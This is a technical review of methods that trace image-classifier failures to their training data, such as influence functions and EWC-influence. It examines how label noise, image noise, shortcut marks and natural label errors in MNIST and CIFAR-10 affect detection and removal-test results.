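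A neural network offers no practical way to calculate with the full distributions. Tanno and colleagues replace each one with a single set of parameters, $\hat\theta$ for the trained network and $\hat\theta_{+\mathcal{F}}$ for the network after the update:

$$\tilde r(z) = \log p(z\mid\hat\theta) - \log p(z\mid\hat\theta_{+\mathcal{F}}).$$

The score of an example $z$ is the rise in its loss when the network learns the failures. If a 1 is labelled 7 and the probability of that recorded label falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the score is $\ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$. If a 1 is correctly labelled and the probability of its label rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is −0.41. Examples with positive scores are the suspected causes of the failures.

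### Elastic weight consolidation and the influence function

How should the network learn the failures? Training on them alone could damage everything else it has learned, and the loss would then rise on most of the training set for no good reason. Tanno and colleagues borrow elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network something new while protecting what it already knows. The updated parameters maximise

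$$\log p(\mathcal{F}\mid\theta) - \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} G\,(\theta-\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The matrix $G$ is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on the training data depend on each parameter. Important parameters are stiff and unimportant ones can move freely. To save memory, Tanno and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $G$, and in their comparisons they set $\lambda$ to zero.

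With $\lambda$ at zero, the maximum satisfies

$$\theta = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{N}\,G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\mathcal{F}\mid\theta).$$

The unknown $\theta$ appears on both sides, so finding it takes many small steps. The ordinary influence function takes a single step. It evaluates the gradient on the right at the old parameters $\hat\theta$ and uses some step size $\gamma$. It also assumes that $\log p(z\mid\theta)$ changes in a straight line, so the score becomes

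$$\tilde r(z) \approx -\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\mathcal{F}\mid\hat\theta)^{\top}\, G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid\hat\theta).$$

The loss is minus the log probability, and the two minus signs cancel. This is therefore the formula of Koh and Liang with $G$ in the place of the Hessian and the whole failure set in the place of one test image. (Tanno and colleagues describe the two as having opposite signs, but in the form that Koh and Liang use, both are positive for harmful examples.)

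The single step can go badly wrong. Suppose one failure depends on one parameter, $\theta$, and the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Let $\hat\theta = -2$, where this probability is 0.12, and let $G^{-1}/N = 4$. The single step goes to $\theta = 1.52$, where the probability is 0.82, but the true maximum is at $\theta = 0$, where it is 0.5. The step overshoots because the gradient shrinks as the network learns the right answer. With many failures, some of which need a much smaller push than others, the single step can also go in the wrong direction.

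The straight-line assumption matters most for flips that the network has memorised. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.98 and the update lowers it to 0.3, the loss on that label rises by 1.18, but the straight line predicts a rise of only 0.09. EWC-influence, Tanno and colleagues' version of the score, measures the loss after the update and so captures the whole rise. This could explain some of its advantage in the experiments, although they did not test this.

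### The label-noise experiment

For MNIST, Tanno and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on only 3,000 images to make the task harder. For CIFAR-10, they trained a 50-layer ResNet on the full training set. In both cases, they flipped labels between similar classes and then collected every test image that the trained network misclassified.

They split these failures in half. They used the query failures to calculate the scores and the held-out failures to check whether deleting the top-ranked examples also fixed errors not used in the scoring. The split guards against a method that finds training images connected only to the query failures.

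They compared EWC-influence with three other methods. Two were versions of the ordinary influence function that approximate the product with the inverse matrix in different ways. The third, SGD-influence, retraces the steps of training to estimate how the parameters would have changed without each example. All results are averages over five runs.

EWC-influence ranked mislabelled images earlier than the other three methods did and came closest to an oracle that lists all the images with flipped labels first. Its top-ranked images had wrong labels, and the 16 images it ranked as least harmful were correctly labelled and from the same classes. The paper's plot shows the order of the methods clearly, but the paper doesn't give the values needed to measure the gaps between them.

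All the methods got gradually worse with fewer query failures. EWC-influence kept the best precision and recall even with a twentieth of the original query set, which for MNIST was about 20 images. It was also faster than the other methods on both datasets:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, stochastic approximation | 16.4 s | 1,322 s |
| Influence function, gradient descent | 11.2 s | 996 s |
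| SGD-influence | 185.1 s | 8,301 s |
| EWC-influence | 9.8 s | 496 s |

On CIFAR-10, this takes about eight minutes with EWC-influence and more than two hours with SGD-influence. On MNIST, the difference between EWC-influence and the faster influence function is too small to matter.

### Deleting the suspects

The evaluation had two halves, finding flipped labels and a removal test. In the removal test, Tanno and colleagues deleted the top-ranked examples, continued training the same network on the rest, and measured its accuracy on the query failures, the held-out failures and the remaining test images, all of which the original network had classified correctly.

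They kept training the old network because a new one trained from scratch might differ from it in ways unrelated to the deleted images. The drawback is that the flips helped shape the old network's parameters, and further training may not erase all of their effect.

The original network's errors determine which test images count as failures, so its accuracy is 0 on the failures and 1 on the remaining images by definition. Any change to the network can only raise the first accuracy and lower the second. Even a useless change would fix a few borderline errors and create a few others, so a rise in accuracy on the failures means little unless it is larger than the rise from deleting the same number of random training images.

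All four methods passed that test. EWC-influence gave the largest improvement on the failures and did not reduce accuracy on the remaining images.

A successful repair does not prove that a method has found the causes. Tanno and colleagues also trained the network on the query failures with their correct labels. This fixed more of the held-out failures than deleting the suspected causes did, without identifying any cause. But accuracy on the remaining images was lower, by 6% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, so the removal test needs to measure accuracy on those images too. Deleting the suspected causes and also training on the failures gave the best balance between fixing failures and preserving accuracy on the remaining images.

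They also tried to remove the effect of the top 15% of suspects without further training on the other images. EWC can do this when run in reverse, making the suspects less probable while keeping the important parameters in place. On MNIST, this came much closer to the result of ordinary further training than an earlier single-step method did. On CIFAR-10, it fixed up to 5% more of the failures than the single-step method, which was less than 1% ahead on the remaining images.

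### Beating the semi-oracle

The removal test needs a reference for how much repair is possible. Tanno and colleagues used a "semi-oracle", the original network trained further on the training set with all the flipped examples deleted. If the flips alone caused the failures, no method should be able to do better than the semi-oracle.

On MNIST, all four methods overtook the semi-oracle on the failures after deleting about 1,000 images, a third of the training set, even when the scores came from only about 20 query failures. Tanno and colleagues conclude that the flipped labels were a major cause of the failures but that other harmful examples contributed too. They report no such result for label noise on CIFAR-10.

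This is direct evidence against the third premise, that unaltered examples caused no comparable share of the failures. It also changes how to read the scores for finding flips. If 600 of the 3,000 labels were wrong, at least 400 of the 1,000 deleted images would have had correct labels, and precision would have been at most 0.6. The ranking looks mediocre against the corruption record at the same point where deleting the images it ranks highest begins to work better than deleting every flip.

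A network trained on 3,000 images makes mistakes even when every label is right, so the failure set includes those mistakes as well as the ones the flips caused. Zhang, Zhu and Wright describe three situations in which a model gets trusted items wrong although no training label is at fault: the model is too simple for the true boundary between the classes, the training data barely cover the region in question, or the model has overfitted in a region where the classes overlap. When they ran DUTI on examples of all three, it flagged training examples that were correctly labelled. Poor coverage seems likely with so few MNIST images.

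The unaltered images among the 1,000 may be good training examples. Deleting a good 7 can move the decision boundary enough to correct the network's misclassification of a nearby 1, but someone cleaning the dataset would still want to keep that 7.

Another possible explanation is that the semi-oracle deletes the flipped images instead of correcting them. The classes with label noise then have fewer images than the others, and a method that also deletes some images from competing classes may partly restore the balance. A network trained further with all the labels corrected would be a stronger reference, and the methods might not have beaten it.

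The choice of settings also favours the methods. The run times are for each method's best hyperparameters, which Tanno and colleagues chose by accuracy on the failure set after the repair. They do not say which half of the failures they used. If they used the held-out half, the repair results are somewhat too good, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. A twentieth of the query set is about 20 images, which suggests a few hundred held-out failures and a standard error of about two to four percentage points for a single accuracy. The semi-oracle had no comparable tuning, and nobody chose how many images to delete for it.

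Tuning alone probably does not explain why all four methods overtook it, including with tiny query sets, but the tuning makes the size of their lead hard to trust. If the same hyperparameters also produced the detection curves, the methods were tuned to repair failures, and different settings might have found more flips and repaired less.

### Later work on finding and repairing

Much of the later work is on corrective unlearning, which means removing the effects of bad training data from a finished model when only some of the bad data are known. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that retraining without the known bad examples is not a gold standard for this task, because the undiscovered ones are still in the training set. It reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when less than 80% of the bad data has been found, and fail when the corruption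 is adversarial or very widespread.

Recall therefore matters more for repair than a detection curve suggests. If 70% of the MNIST ones are labelled 7, for example, the correct labels become the majority only after more than four sevenths of the mislabelled images are deleted. A method that finds half of the mislabelled images has a respectable recall of 0.5, but a classifier retrained on the remaining data would still classify ones as sevens.

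*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) varies how much of the corrupted data is known, from 10% to 100%, and how regular the corruption is. It finds that both strongly affect how well unlearning methods work, and presents a method that does well across the whole range. A result for random label flips with a complete corruption record therefore covers only one combination of these two factors.

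*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) injects label noise into a separate proxy dataset, works out the direction in which that noise moves the network's parameters, and moves them the opposite way. This requires neither the training data nor a list of suspected errors. In one experiment, the network was trained on the ordinary MNIST training set, with no injected errors, and the noisy proxy came from the test set. The experimenters recorded the first 64 training images whose predictions stopped matching their labels, as candidates for labelling errors already in MNIST.

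Li, Fan and colleagues ran a larger version of the removal test. They retrained networks without the examples their method had flagged and compared the results with removing random examples. Removing the flagged examples worked better in all 22 settings, with gains of 28 to 47 percentage points when 60% of the labels were wrong. Between 90% and 99.7% of the removed examples had wrong labels on CIFAR and on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and 73% to 77% did on Food-101N, whose labels come from the web. These results are good evidence for cleaning a dataset before training, but weaker evidence for identifying the causes of failures, because the method looks for wrong labels in general and does not start from a failure set.

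In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trace failures to stages of training instead of single images. In one MNIST experiment, they put the mislabelled images into known training steps, estimated how those steps affected each test image, and then retrained with the steps skipped. The estimates correlated with the actual changes at about 0.95. Comparing the two checks the size of the effect on other images, which a record of the corrupted labels cannot do. Treating the mislabelled images as one group also avoids the problem of adding up their separate effects.

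In a CIFAR-10 test with images that an attacker had tampered with, the method could pick out the affected batches when the tampered images were concentrated in a few of them, but it was less able to do so when they were spread evenly over all the batches. Most label-noise tests flip labels at random, so their mislabelled images are also spread evenly over the batches.

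## Noise in the images themselves

An image of a 7 labelled as a 1 pushes a classifier towards a mistake, but a correctly labelled 7 with a few specks may do no harm. If the specks are harmless, a method for finding the causes of failures should not flag that image.

### Random noise

In 2022, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four of the ten classes, or about 12% of each training set, and left every label unchanged. They scored the training images using half of the misclassified test images in those four classes. They then deleted the 1,000 highest-ranked training images in MNIST, or 20,000 in CIFAR-10, and continued training the network on the rest.

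EWC-influence scores each training image by how much the loss on that image rises when the network learns to classify the failures correctly. It selected few of the altered images, yet deleting the images it did select fixed more failures than deleting those selected by any other method, with about the same accuracy on the remaining test images. Deleting every altered image fixed few failures. Tanno and colleagues conclude that the images EWC-influence selected were more harmful than the altered ones.

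The size of the training sets gives the scores that a random ranking and a perfect one would have had:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Altered images | about 360 | 6,000 |
| Images deleted | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Altered images among them by chance | about 120 | 2,400 |
| Precision by chance | 12% | 12% |
| Highest possible precision | 36% | 30% |

EWC-influence came first in the removal test, but it largely avoids the altered images, so its precision would be below the 12% expected from a random order of the training set. A perfect detector of the 360 altered images would have had the best possible precision, but deleting those images would have fixed very little.

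### Why the precision fell below chance

A method unaffected by the specks would probably score about 12%. The altered images ranked lower than such a method would place them, most likely because of their labels. The failures were misread 1s, 6s, 7s and 9s, and the altered images were correctly labeled examples of the same digits.

A simplified influence score, which uses only the last layer and ignores curvature, makes the effect of the label clear. Write $q$ for the network's probabilities on a misread test image of class $y$, and $p$ for its probabilities on a training image that also has the label $y$. The score is the product of two factors. One is the inner product of the two images' features, which cannot be negative in these networks because they set negative activations to zero. The other is

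$$(q-e_y)\cdot(p-e_y) = (1-q_y)(1-p_y) + \sum_{k\neq y} q_k\,p_k,$$

which cannot be negative either. The two gradients therefore never conflict, and by this measure a speckled 7 labelled 7 can only help a misread 7. It can still do harm to other failures, such as a 1 that the network reads as a 7. An ordinary 4 has no such built-in advantage with any of the failures.

The real scores also correct for curvature, and Koh and Liang showed that a correctly labelled image can then count as harmful. So the labels only bias the ranking towards the six unaffected classes. But those classes contain about 1,800 images in MNIST and 30,000 in CIFAR-10, enough to fill the whole deletion list with unaltered images.

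A chance level of 12% is therefore too crude, because it ignores class. It would be better to count only the selected images from the four affected classes, where 30% of all images are altered. If a method selects 100 images from these classes and about 30 are altered, the noise does not affect its selection. If only five are altered, the method rates noisy images as less harmful than clean ones of the same class.

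### Was the noise really harmless?

Tanno and colleagues explain the result in two ways. The noise itself did little damage, but it left fewer clean images in the four affected classes, so deleting images from the other classes restored the balance. Many of the images that EWC-influence ranked as most harmful also looked ambiguous, such as misshapen digits and close-up views of vehicles. One was a 3 mislabeled as a 5 in MNIST, an error other researchers had also reported.

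The shortage of clean images complicates the claim that the noise was harmless. If the shortage caused failures, then the noise caused them by reducing the number of clean images. Deleting the noisy images cannot reveal this effect, because each affected class in CIFAR-10 has 3,500 clean images with or without the 1,500 noisy ones.

Deleting noisy images can even make the classifier worse, since a 7 with speckles still shows most of the digit. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* that the training examples a method identifies as causes of a model's errors may hold both beneficial and detrimental information, so simply erasing them can do damage.

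The experiment also deleted many more images than correcting the imbalance would require. Reducing the six unaffected CIFAR-10 classes to 3,500 images each would take 9,000 deletions, but the experiment made 20,000. If all of these came from the unaffected classes, each would keep about 1,670 images on average, compared with 5,000 in each affected class. That would create a new imbalance in favour of the classes whose failures the experimenters wanted to fix.

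Such an imbalance can fix failures by itself. Suppose the network gives a test picture of a cat a probability of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "frog". If cats become three times as common relative to frogs in the training set, a well-calibrated classifier triples the odds of "cat", which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.56. The failure disappears even if none of the deleted frog pictures was a bad training example.

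The same shift would also make the model misclassify some frogs as cats, so accuracy on the remaining test images matters. EWC-influence did about as well on those images as the other methods, but this does not rule out that all the methods reduced accuracy. The deletions also may not have been so one-sided, since the evidence about which classes they came from is a display of the 16 highest-ranked images for each dataset.

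A few further comparisons would separate these explanations:

- **Training on the clean images.** Any failure that also occurs in a network trained on the original, noise-free data probably has some other cause. With only 3,000 MNIST images, there may be many.
- **Restoring instead of deleting.** If putting the original images back fixes many failures and deleting the noisy ones fixes few, the loss of good images did the damage.
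- **Deleting at random within classes.** This would delete as many images from each class as EWC-influence did, but choose them at random. If it fixes just as many failures, the benefit came from the class balance. If it fixes fewer, the particular images mattered, as the explanation based on ambiguous digits predicts.
- **Accuracy by class.** A gain for cats at the expense of frogs would point to a shift in class balance.

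Of these, random deletion within classes seems the most useful, because it tests directly whether EWC-influence found harmful images or only harmful proportions.

Looking at the top-ranked images is a weak substitute. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* shows the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified MNIST digit, and all ten had flipped labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Because 20% of the labels were flipped, ten random picks would contain two flipped labels on average, and three or more about a third of the time, yet the paper treats three as more than chance would produce. The odd scans may or may not have caused the error.

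### Adversarial images

Tanno and colleagues also ran the test with adversarial images, many of which had labels that contradicted what a person would see. The numbers of altered and deleted images, the chance level, and the highest possible precision were the same as for random noise.

This time most of the methods, including EWC-influence, found the altered images more often than chance, because the images now harmed the model and the methods detect harmful training images. Deleting all of the altered images also fixed considerably more failures than it had with random noise.

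EWC-influence's precision was thus above chance in one experiment and below chance in the other, although both altered the same number of images in the same classes. Given the removal test results, the simpler explanation is that EWC-influence found harmful images in both experiments, but the record of which images were corrupted predicted harm well in only one. Precision alone would suggest that the method is good for one kind of noise and poor for the other.

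Even with adversarial images, the record of which images were altered did not fully account for the failures. For most methods, deleting the top-ranked images fixed many more failures than deleting every altered image. Tanno and colleagues take this as evidence that other training images also contributed. Each deletion list included at least 640 unaltered images out of 1,000 for MNIST and at least 14,000 out of 20,000 for CIFAR-10, so some of the repair must have come from deleting unaltered images.

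But the comparison is uneven, because the methods could delete almost three times as many images as the corruption record contained for MNIST, and over three times as many for CIFAR-10. The failures again came from the four affected classes, so shifting the class balance could have helped here too. A fairer comparison would be to delete the 360 altered MNIST images plus 640 random images from the unaffected classes. If deleting the top-ranked images still fixed more failures than that, the evidence that other images were harmful would be much stronger.

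The corruption record may also list images that were never bad. If the small changes to an image failed to mislead the classifiers that supplied the labels, the image kept its correct label and is practically an ordinary training example. It still counts as altered, so a method that leaves it out loses recall.

### Corrupted images and images from another dataset

The removal test made the low precision in the random-noise experiment interpretable. A larger comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues, first presented at a workshop in 2024, measures only detection. It compares self-influence with three scores based on held-out images. The comparison covers MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training examples altered in the main tests.

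Self-influence was good at finding uniform label noise, but none of the four scores could reliably find images with altered brightness or added stripes, and none could pick out images that came from another dataset. The F1 values for image noise appear only in charts, and the chance level is about 0.10.

The result for foreign images is striking because the network had learned them perfectly. All the foreign images in a training set shared one randomly chosen label, so pictures of shirts added to MNIST might all be labeled 4. A trained 20-layer network gave that label to 100% of the foreign images in all three datasets.

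That success probably explains why self-influence missed them. Shirts look like each other and unlike digits, so the network can easily learn to label them all as 4s. Once it gives each shirt a probability of 0.99 for 4, the squared gap between prediction and label is about 0.0002. For an ordinary digit with a probability of 0.9, the gap is about 0.02, a hundred times larger. Unless the shirts have much longer feature vectors, they will have lower self-influence scores than the digits and so appear less suspicious.

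Scores based on held-out images have a different problem. The held-out set contains only digits, and labeling a shirt as a 4 has little effect on how the network classifies a handwritten 7. The shirts may therefore have almost no effect on the network's predictions for the held-out images, even if they completely determine how it would classify another shirt.

Whether this is a failure of the methods depends on what they are used for. Someone cleaning the dataset would want to find the shirts, but someone looking for the causes of misread digits would not if the shirts did no harm. Myrtakis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which anomalous training examples hardly affected a model's performance, and ask whether this means such examples have little influence. They cannot tell from their experiment, because they never remove the anomalies and retrain the model.

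The same gap affects the result for corrupted images. Myrtakis and colleagues note that brightness changes and added stripes are known to impair a model's generalisation, but that evidence comes from testing models on MNIST-C. Training on such images may be harmless or even useful, since it can prepare a network for bad lighting. If so, a good measure of harm would produce a low F1.

Earlier work reported that self-influence could find anomalies in generative models, which learn to produce images. Myrtakis and colleagues did not find this for classifiers, possibly because a generative model has to reproduce every detail of an unusual image, while a classifier only has to label it correctly.

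The stage of training at which self-influence is measured may also matter. In tests on tabular data, the experimenters made one class rare and used self-influence to look for its members. Self-influence summed over all of training had an F1 close to zero on two multiclass datasets. Self-influence from the first epoch alone found every rare example in one of them and had an F1 of about 0.6 on the other. Foreign images might also stand out early, before the network learns the rule that covers them, but the paper reports no such test.

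Several features of the set-up make the negative result for images less general than it looks:

- **Last layer only.** The experimenters computed influence from the weights of the last layer. If the earlier layers already ignore changes in brightness, a bright 7 and an ordinary 7 have almost the same features there, and no score based on them can tell the two apart.
- **Brief fine-tuning.** All the image networks had already trained on other data and trained for only a few more steps on the altered images. A network trained from scratch would depend much more on those images and might show larger effects.
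- **Earlier training on CIFAR-10.** In the CIFAR-10 tests, the 20-layer network already knew what an ordinary frog looks like, so a striped frog had less opportunity to do damage.
- **Small samples.** Each experiment used a tenth of a dataset and kept a fifth of that for validation, so networks trained on only a few thousand images.

These conditions resemble common practice, since many people fine-tune an existing network on a small dataset. The experiment is good evidence that the four scores do not reliably detect damaged and foreign images in that situation. It is much weaker evidence that influence methods in general cannot trace failures to such images, because the experiment never started from a failure that the images had caused.

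### Marks tied to one class

If some training images of one class carry an added mark, such as a white square on frogs, the network may learn the mark as a shortcut and label any image with the square as a frog. A good attribution method should trace those mistakes to the marked frog images.

The expected answer is clearer than for random noise because the model can learn the shortcut between white squares and frogs only from the marked images.

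The specks in the experiment by Tanno and colleagues could also have worked as a mark. They appeared only on 1s, 6s, 7s and 9s, so a network could have learned that a speckled digit is never a 3. This would not have mattered in the experiment, because the test images had no specks. But if someone added specks to test images of 3s and the network then classified them as 7s, the speckled training images would be the likely cause. An attribution method that correctly ranked those images low for failures on speck-free test images should rank them at the top for these new failures, even though the training set and the corruption record are the same.

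*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) used a small box in the centre of the image and a frame around its edge as marks. It scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. A random ranking would therefore score about the share of training images that are marked.

On Animals with Attributes 2, a set of animal photographs, the paper's own method, DualDA, had a perfect score. Representer points scored about 0.2, which is probably well above chance. The other seven methods, including TracIn, TRAK and three versions of the influence function, failed almost completely.

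Small gradients may be part of the reason. A marked frog has the right label and two features that identify it, the frog and the mark, so the network fits it easily and the image's gradient shrinks. But small gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because GradCos also failed, and it compares only the directions of gradients, not their lengths.

DualDA replaces the last layer of the network with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundaries depend on only some of the training images. The score of training image $i$ for class $c$ is

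$$\lambda_{ic}\; f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}},$$

where $f_i$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ are the features of the two images and $\lambda_{ic}$ is the weight of the training image in the boundary for that class. An image far from the boundaries has a weight of zero, and then its score is zero however closely its mark matches the one on the test image.

The test result can depend on $C$, the setting that controls how many images keep a non-zero weight. On MNIST, DualDA failed with $C$ at $10^{-5}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$, but had a perfect score at $10^{-9}$, which lets many more images contribute. Yolcu and colleagues suggest that finding all the marked images requires many of them to have a non-zero weight. The perfect scores are therefore for the best choice of $C$, but someone who suspects a shortcut in real data has no list of marked images to help them choose it.

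Attribution methods may also have a general weakness with shortcuts. *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* (2026) notes that data attribution is itself vulnerable to simplicity bias, the tendency of models to rely on features that are easy to learn but do not predict the class.

A method's success with flipped labels was a poor guide to its success with marks. On the animal photographs, most of the methods that Yolcu and colleagues could score found mislabelled images reasonably well by self-influence, but almost all of them failed to find the marked ones. Representer points did poorly on wrong labels but had the second-best result on marks. The label test scores each training image by its effect on itself, while the mark test scores it by its effect on a marked test image. Only the mark test measures whether a method can trace a mistake to the training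 images that caused it.

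## From injected errors to natural ones

A detection score counts every image that the experimenter did not alter as clean, but the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets also contain wrong labels. EWC-influence ranked one of these errors, a 3 labelled as a 5, among the most harmful MNIST images. It counted as a false alarm because the corruption record did not list it.

### Label errors already in MNIST and CIFAR-10

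*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched the test sets of ten popular datasets for wrong labels. It first used confident learning, which flags an image when a model that was not trained on it gives another class a clearly higher probability than the labelled one. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked each flagged image and said whether it showed the labelled class, the class the model preferred, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

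| Test set (10,000 images) | Flagged | Judged wrong | Majority for the model's class | Majority for neither class | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 (0.15%) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 | 4 | 32 |

The workers saw only flagged images, so the true number of errors may be higher. But they reached no majority answer for 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, and many of those may be closer to illegible than to mislabelled.

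If the training sets are equally bad, MNIST has about 90 wrong labels among its 60,000 and CIFAR-10 about 270 among its 50,000. The effect on a detection score depends on how many errors the experimenter adds. Take a perfect method that ranks every wrong label, injected or not, above every right one, and set the cut-off at the number of injected errors:

| | MNIST, 10% injected | MNIST, 1% injected | CIFAR-10, 10% injected | CIFAR-10, 1% injected |
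|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | 6,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Existing errors missing from the record | 81 | 89 | 243 | 267 |
| Precision if the two kinds mix evenly | 99% | 87% | 95% | 65% |
| Precision if existing errors rank first | 99% | 85% | 95% | 47% |

At the usual injection rate of 10%, the existing errors hardly matter. At 1% on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score 65% or less, while a method that detects none of the existing errors could score 100%. Counting only the errors where a majority of workers agreed on another class would raise the 65% to 85%. AUROC would barely reflect the problem, since it would be 0.995 even in the worst of these cases.

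A script that flips 10% of CIFAR-10's labels at random would correct about three existing errors by accident, and its record of flipped labels would list them as corrupted.

Some labels are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, consider an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and ask whether the rarer label is a mistake. They count a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold, but nobody knows that probability for a blurry CIFAR-10 image. They also note that where data are scarce, a rare but correct example looks much like an error. A yes-or-no record of label errors therefore suits injected flips much better than it suits the other images.

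The method finds injected flips well, but only 15 of the 100 MNIST images it flagged had wrong labels. Most of this gap could come from the rarity of natural errors. The 85 false alarms were 0.85% of the correctly labelled images. If the same test set had 1,000 injected errors, that rate would produce about 77 false alarms, and a method that found all 1,000 errors would have a precision of 93%.

### Errors that depend on the image

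Natural errors also fall on different images than injected ones. A script that relabels a random tenth of the cats as dogs is as likely to pick a clear photo as a blurry one, while a person is much more likely to mislabel the blurry one. Label noise depends on the image when two images of the same class have different chances of receiving a given wrong label.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. The majority vote gives 9.03% wrong labels, and using one worker's answer per image gives 17% to 18%. A "worst" version uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. This version is partly artificial, because building it requires knowing the right answers.

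These rates take CIFAR-10's own labels as correct. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and split on the other 39.73%, but 40.21% of the images received at least one wrong label. In the difference, 0.48% or about 240 images, all three workers gave the same label and CIFAR-10 has a different one. Some of those are probably CIFAR-10's mistakes, and the 240 is close to the 270 estimated from the test set.

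To test whether human labeling errors depend on the image, Wei and colleagues sorted each class's images into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the mix of wrong labels across clusters. They repeated the comparison with injected noise that had the same average class-to-class rates as the human labels. The mix was nearly the same across clusters under the injected noise but clearly different under the human noise, and they rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of noise were the same ($p \approx 10^{-36}$).

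The same pairing shows how much damage each kind does. The table gives the test accuracy of a 34-layer network with standard training:

| Version of the labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, injected errors with the same class-to-class rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | taken as 0% | 92.9% | |
| Majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
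| Worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

At a 9% error rate, human errors lowered accuracy by five points and injected ones by less than one. An injected-noise test at this rate would give an attribution method few noise-caused failures to trace. But the gap depends on the training method. ELR, which is designed for noisy labels, was 0.5 to 1.6 points more accurate with the human errors than with the injected ones.

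Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human errors more easily than injected ones. They put this down to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading images, where the wrong label is easier to fit. This makes training loss and self-influence less useful for finding human errors, because both fall once a network has fitted the wrong label.

### Errors from the web

Not all natural noise is more harmful than injected noise. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected images from Google image search and had three to five people say whether each image matched its label. They used the mismatched images to build training sets with ten error rates from 0% to 80%, and made matching sets with uniform flips. One pair of sets was based on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of everyday objects, and the other on Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car.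 The table shows the best accuracy that standard training reached, averaged over the ten rates:

| Dataset and training | Uniform flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pre-trained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pre-trained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |

In three of the four settings, web errors did less harm, perhaps because a wrong search result is usually still related to the search term. But they were harder to overcome. MentorMix, the researchers' own training method and the best in the paper, added 12.6 points for uniform flips on Mini-ImageNet from scratch and only 2.1 for web errors.

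Web errors also differ from flips in that they often have no correct label to restore. Jiang and colleagues kept the label but swapped the image, often for one that belonged to none of the classes, much like the shirts that Myrtakis and colleagues added to MNIST.

When the label errors were uniform flips, accuracy on clean images rose early in training and then fell as the network memorised the errors. It fell much less with web errors, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the network may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web. Detectors that use the loss from early in training depend on the network learning those patterns first, so they might do worse on web errors, although the paper does not test any detectors.

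Natural errors can do more or less damage than injected ones, depending on where the natural errors come from and which type of injected noise they are compared with. Wei and colleagues used class-dependent noise for the comparison, while Jiang and colleagues used uniform noise.

### Whether the best method stays the best

Someone choosing an attribution method mainly needs to know whether the winner on injected flips also wins on natural errors. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, compared five detectors on CIFAR-10, all built on the same pre-trained image network, CLIP. TracIn, used for self-influence, was the only attribution method. SimiFeat compares an image's label with those of similar images. The zero-shot method matches images to class names without training on any CIFAR-10 labels. SEMD, the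 researchers' own method, applies confident learning to a simple linear classifier. The scores are F1, and the last row gives what a detector would get by flagging every image:

| Detector | Uniform, 60% | One fixed wrong class, 30% | Classifier's top wrong class, 10% | One human worker, 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMD | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TracIn | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
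| SimiFeat | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.884 |
| Zero-shot | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.770 |
| Confident learning | 0.765 | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| Flagging everything | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The methods ranked differently on human errors than on uniform flips. SEMD dropped from first to fourth, and confident learning rose from last to third. TracIn was the most consistent, moving from second to first. But the error rate also fell from 60% to 17%, and confident learning's poor result at 60% may be due more to the rate than to the kind of noise.

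Image-dependent noise came closest to reproducing the detectors' ranking on human label errors, with a rank correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for uniform flips and 0.1 for the fixed wrong class. These correlations are rough because they rest on only five detectors. The image-dependent noise also had the error rate closest to the human one, which could account for some of its higher correlation.

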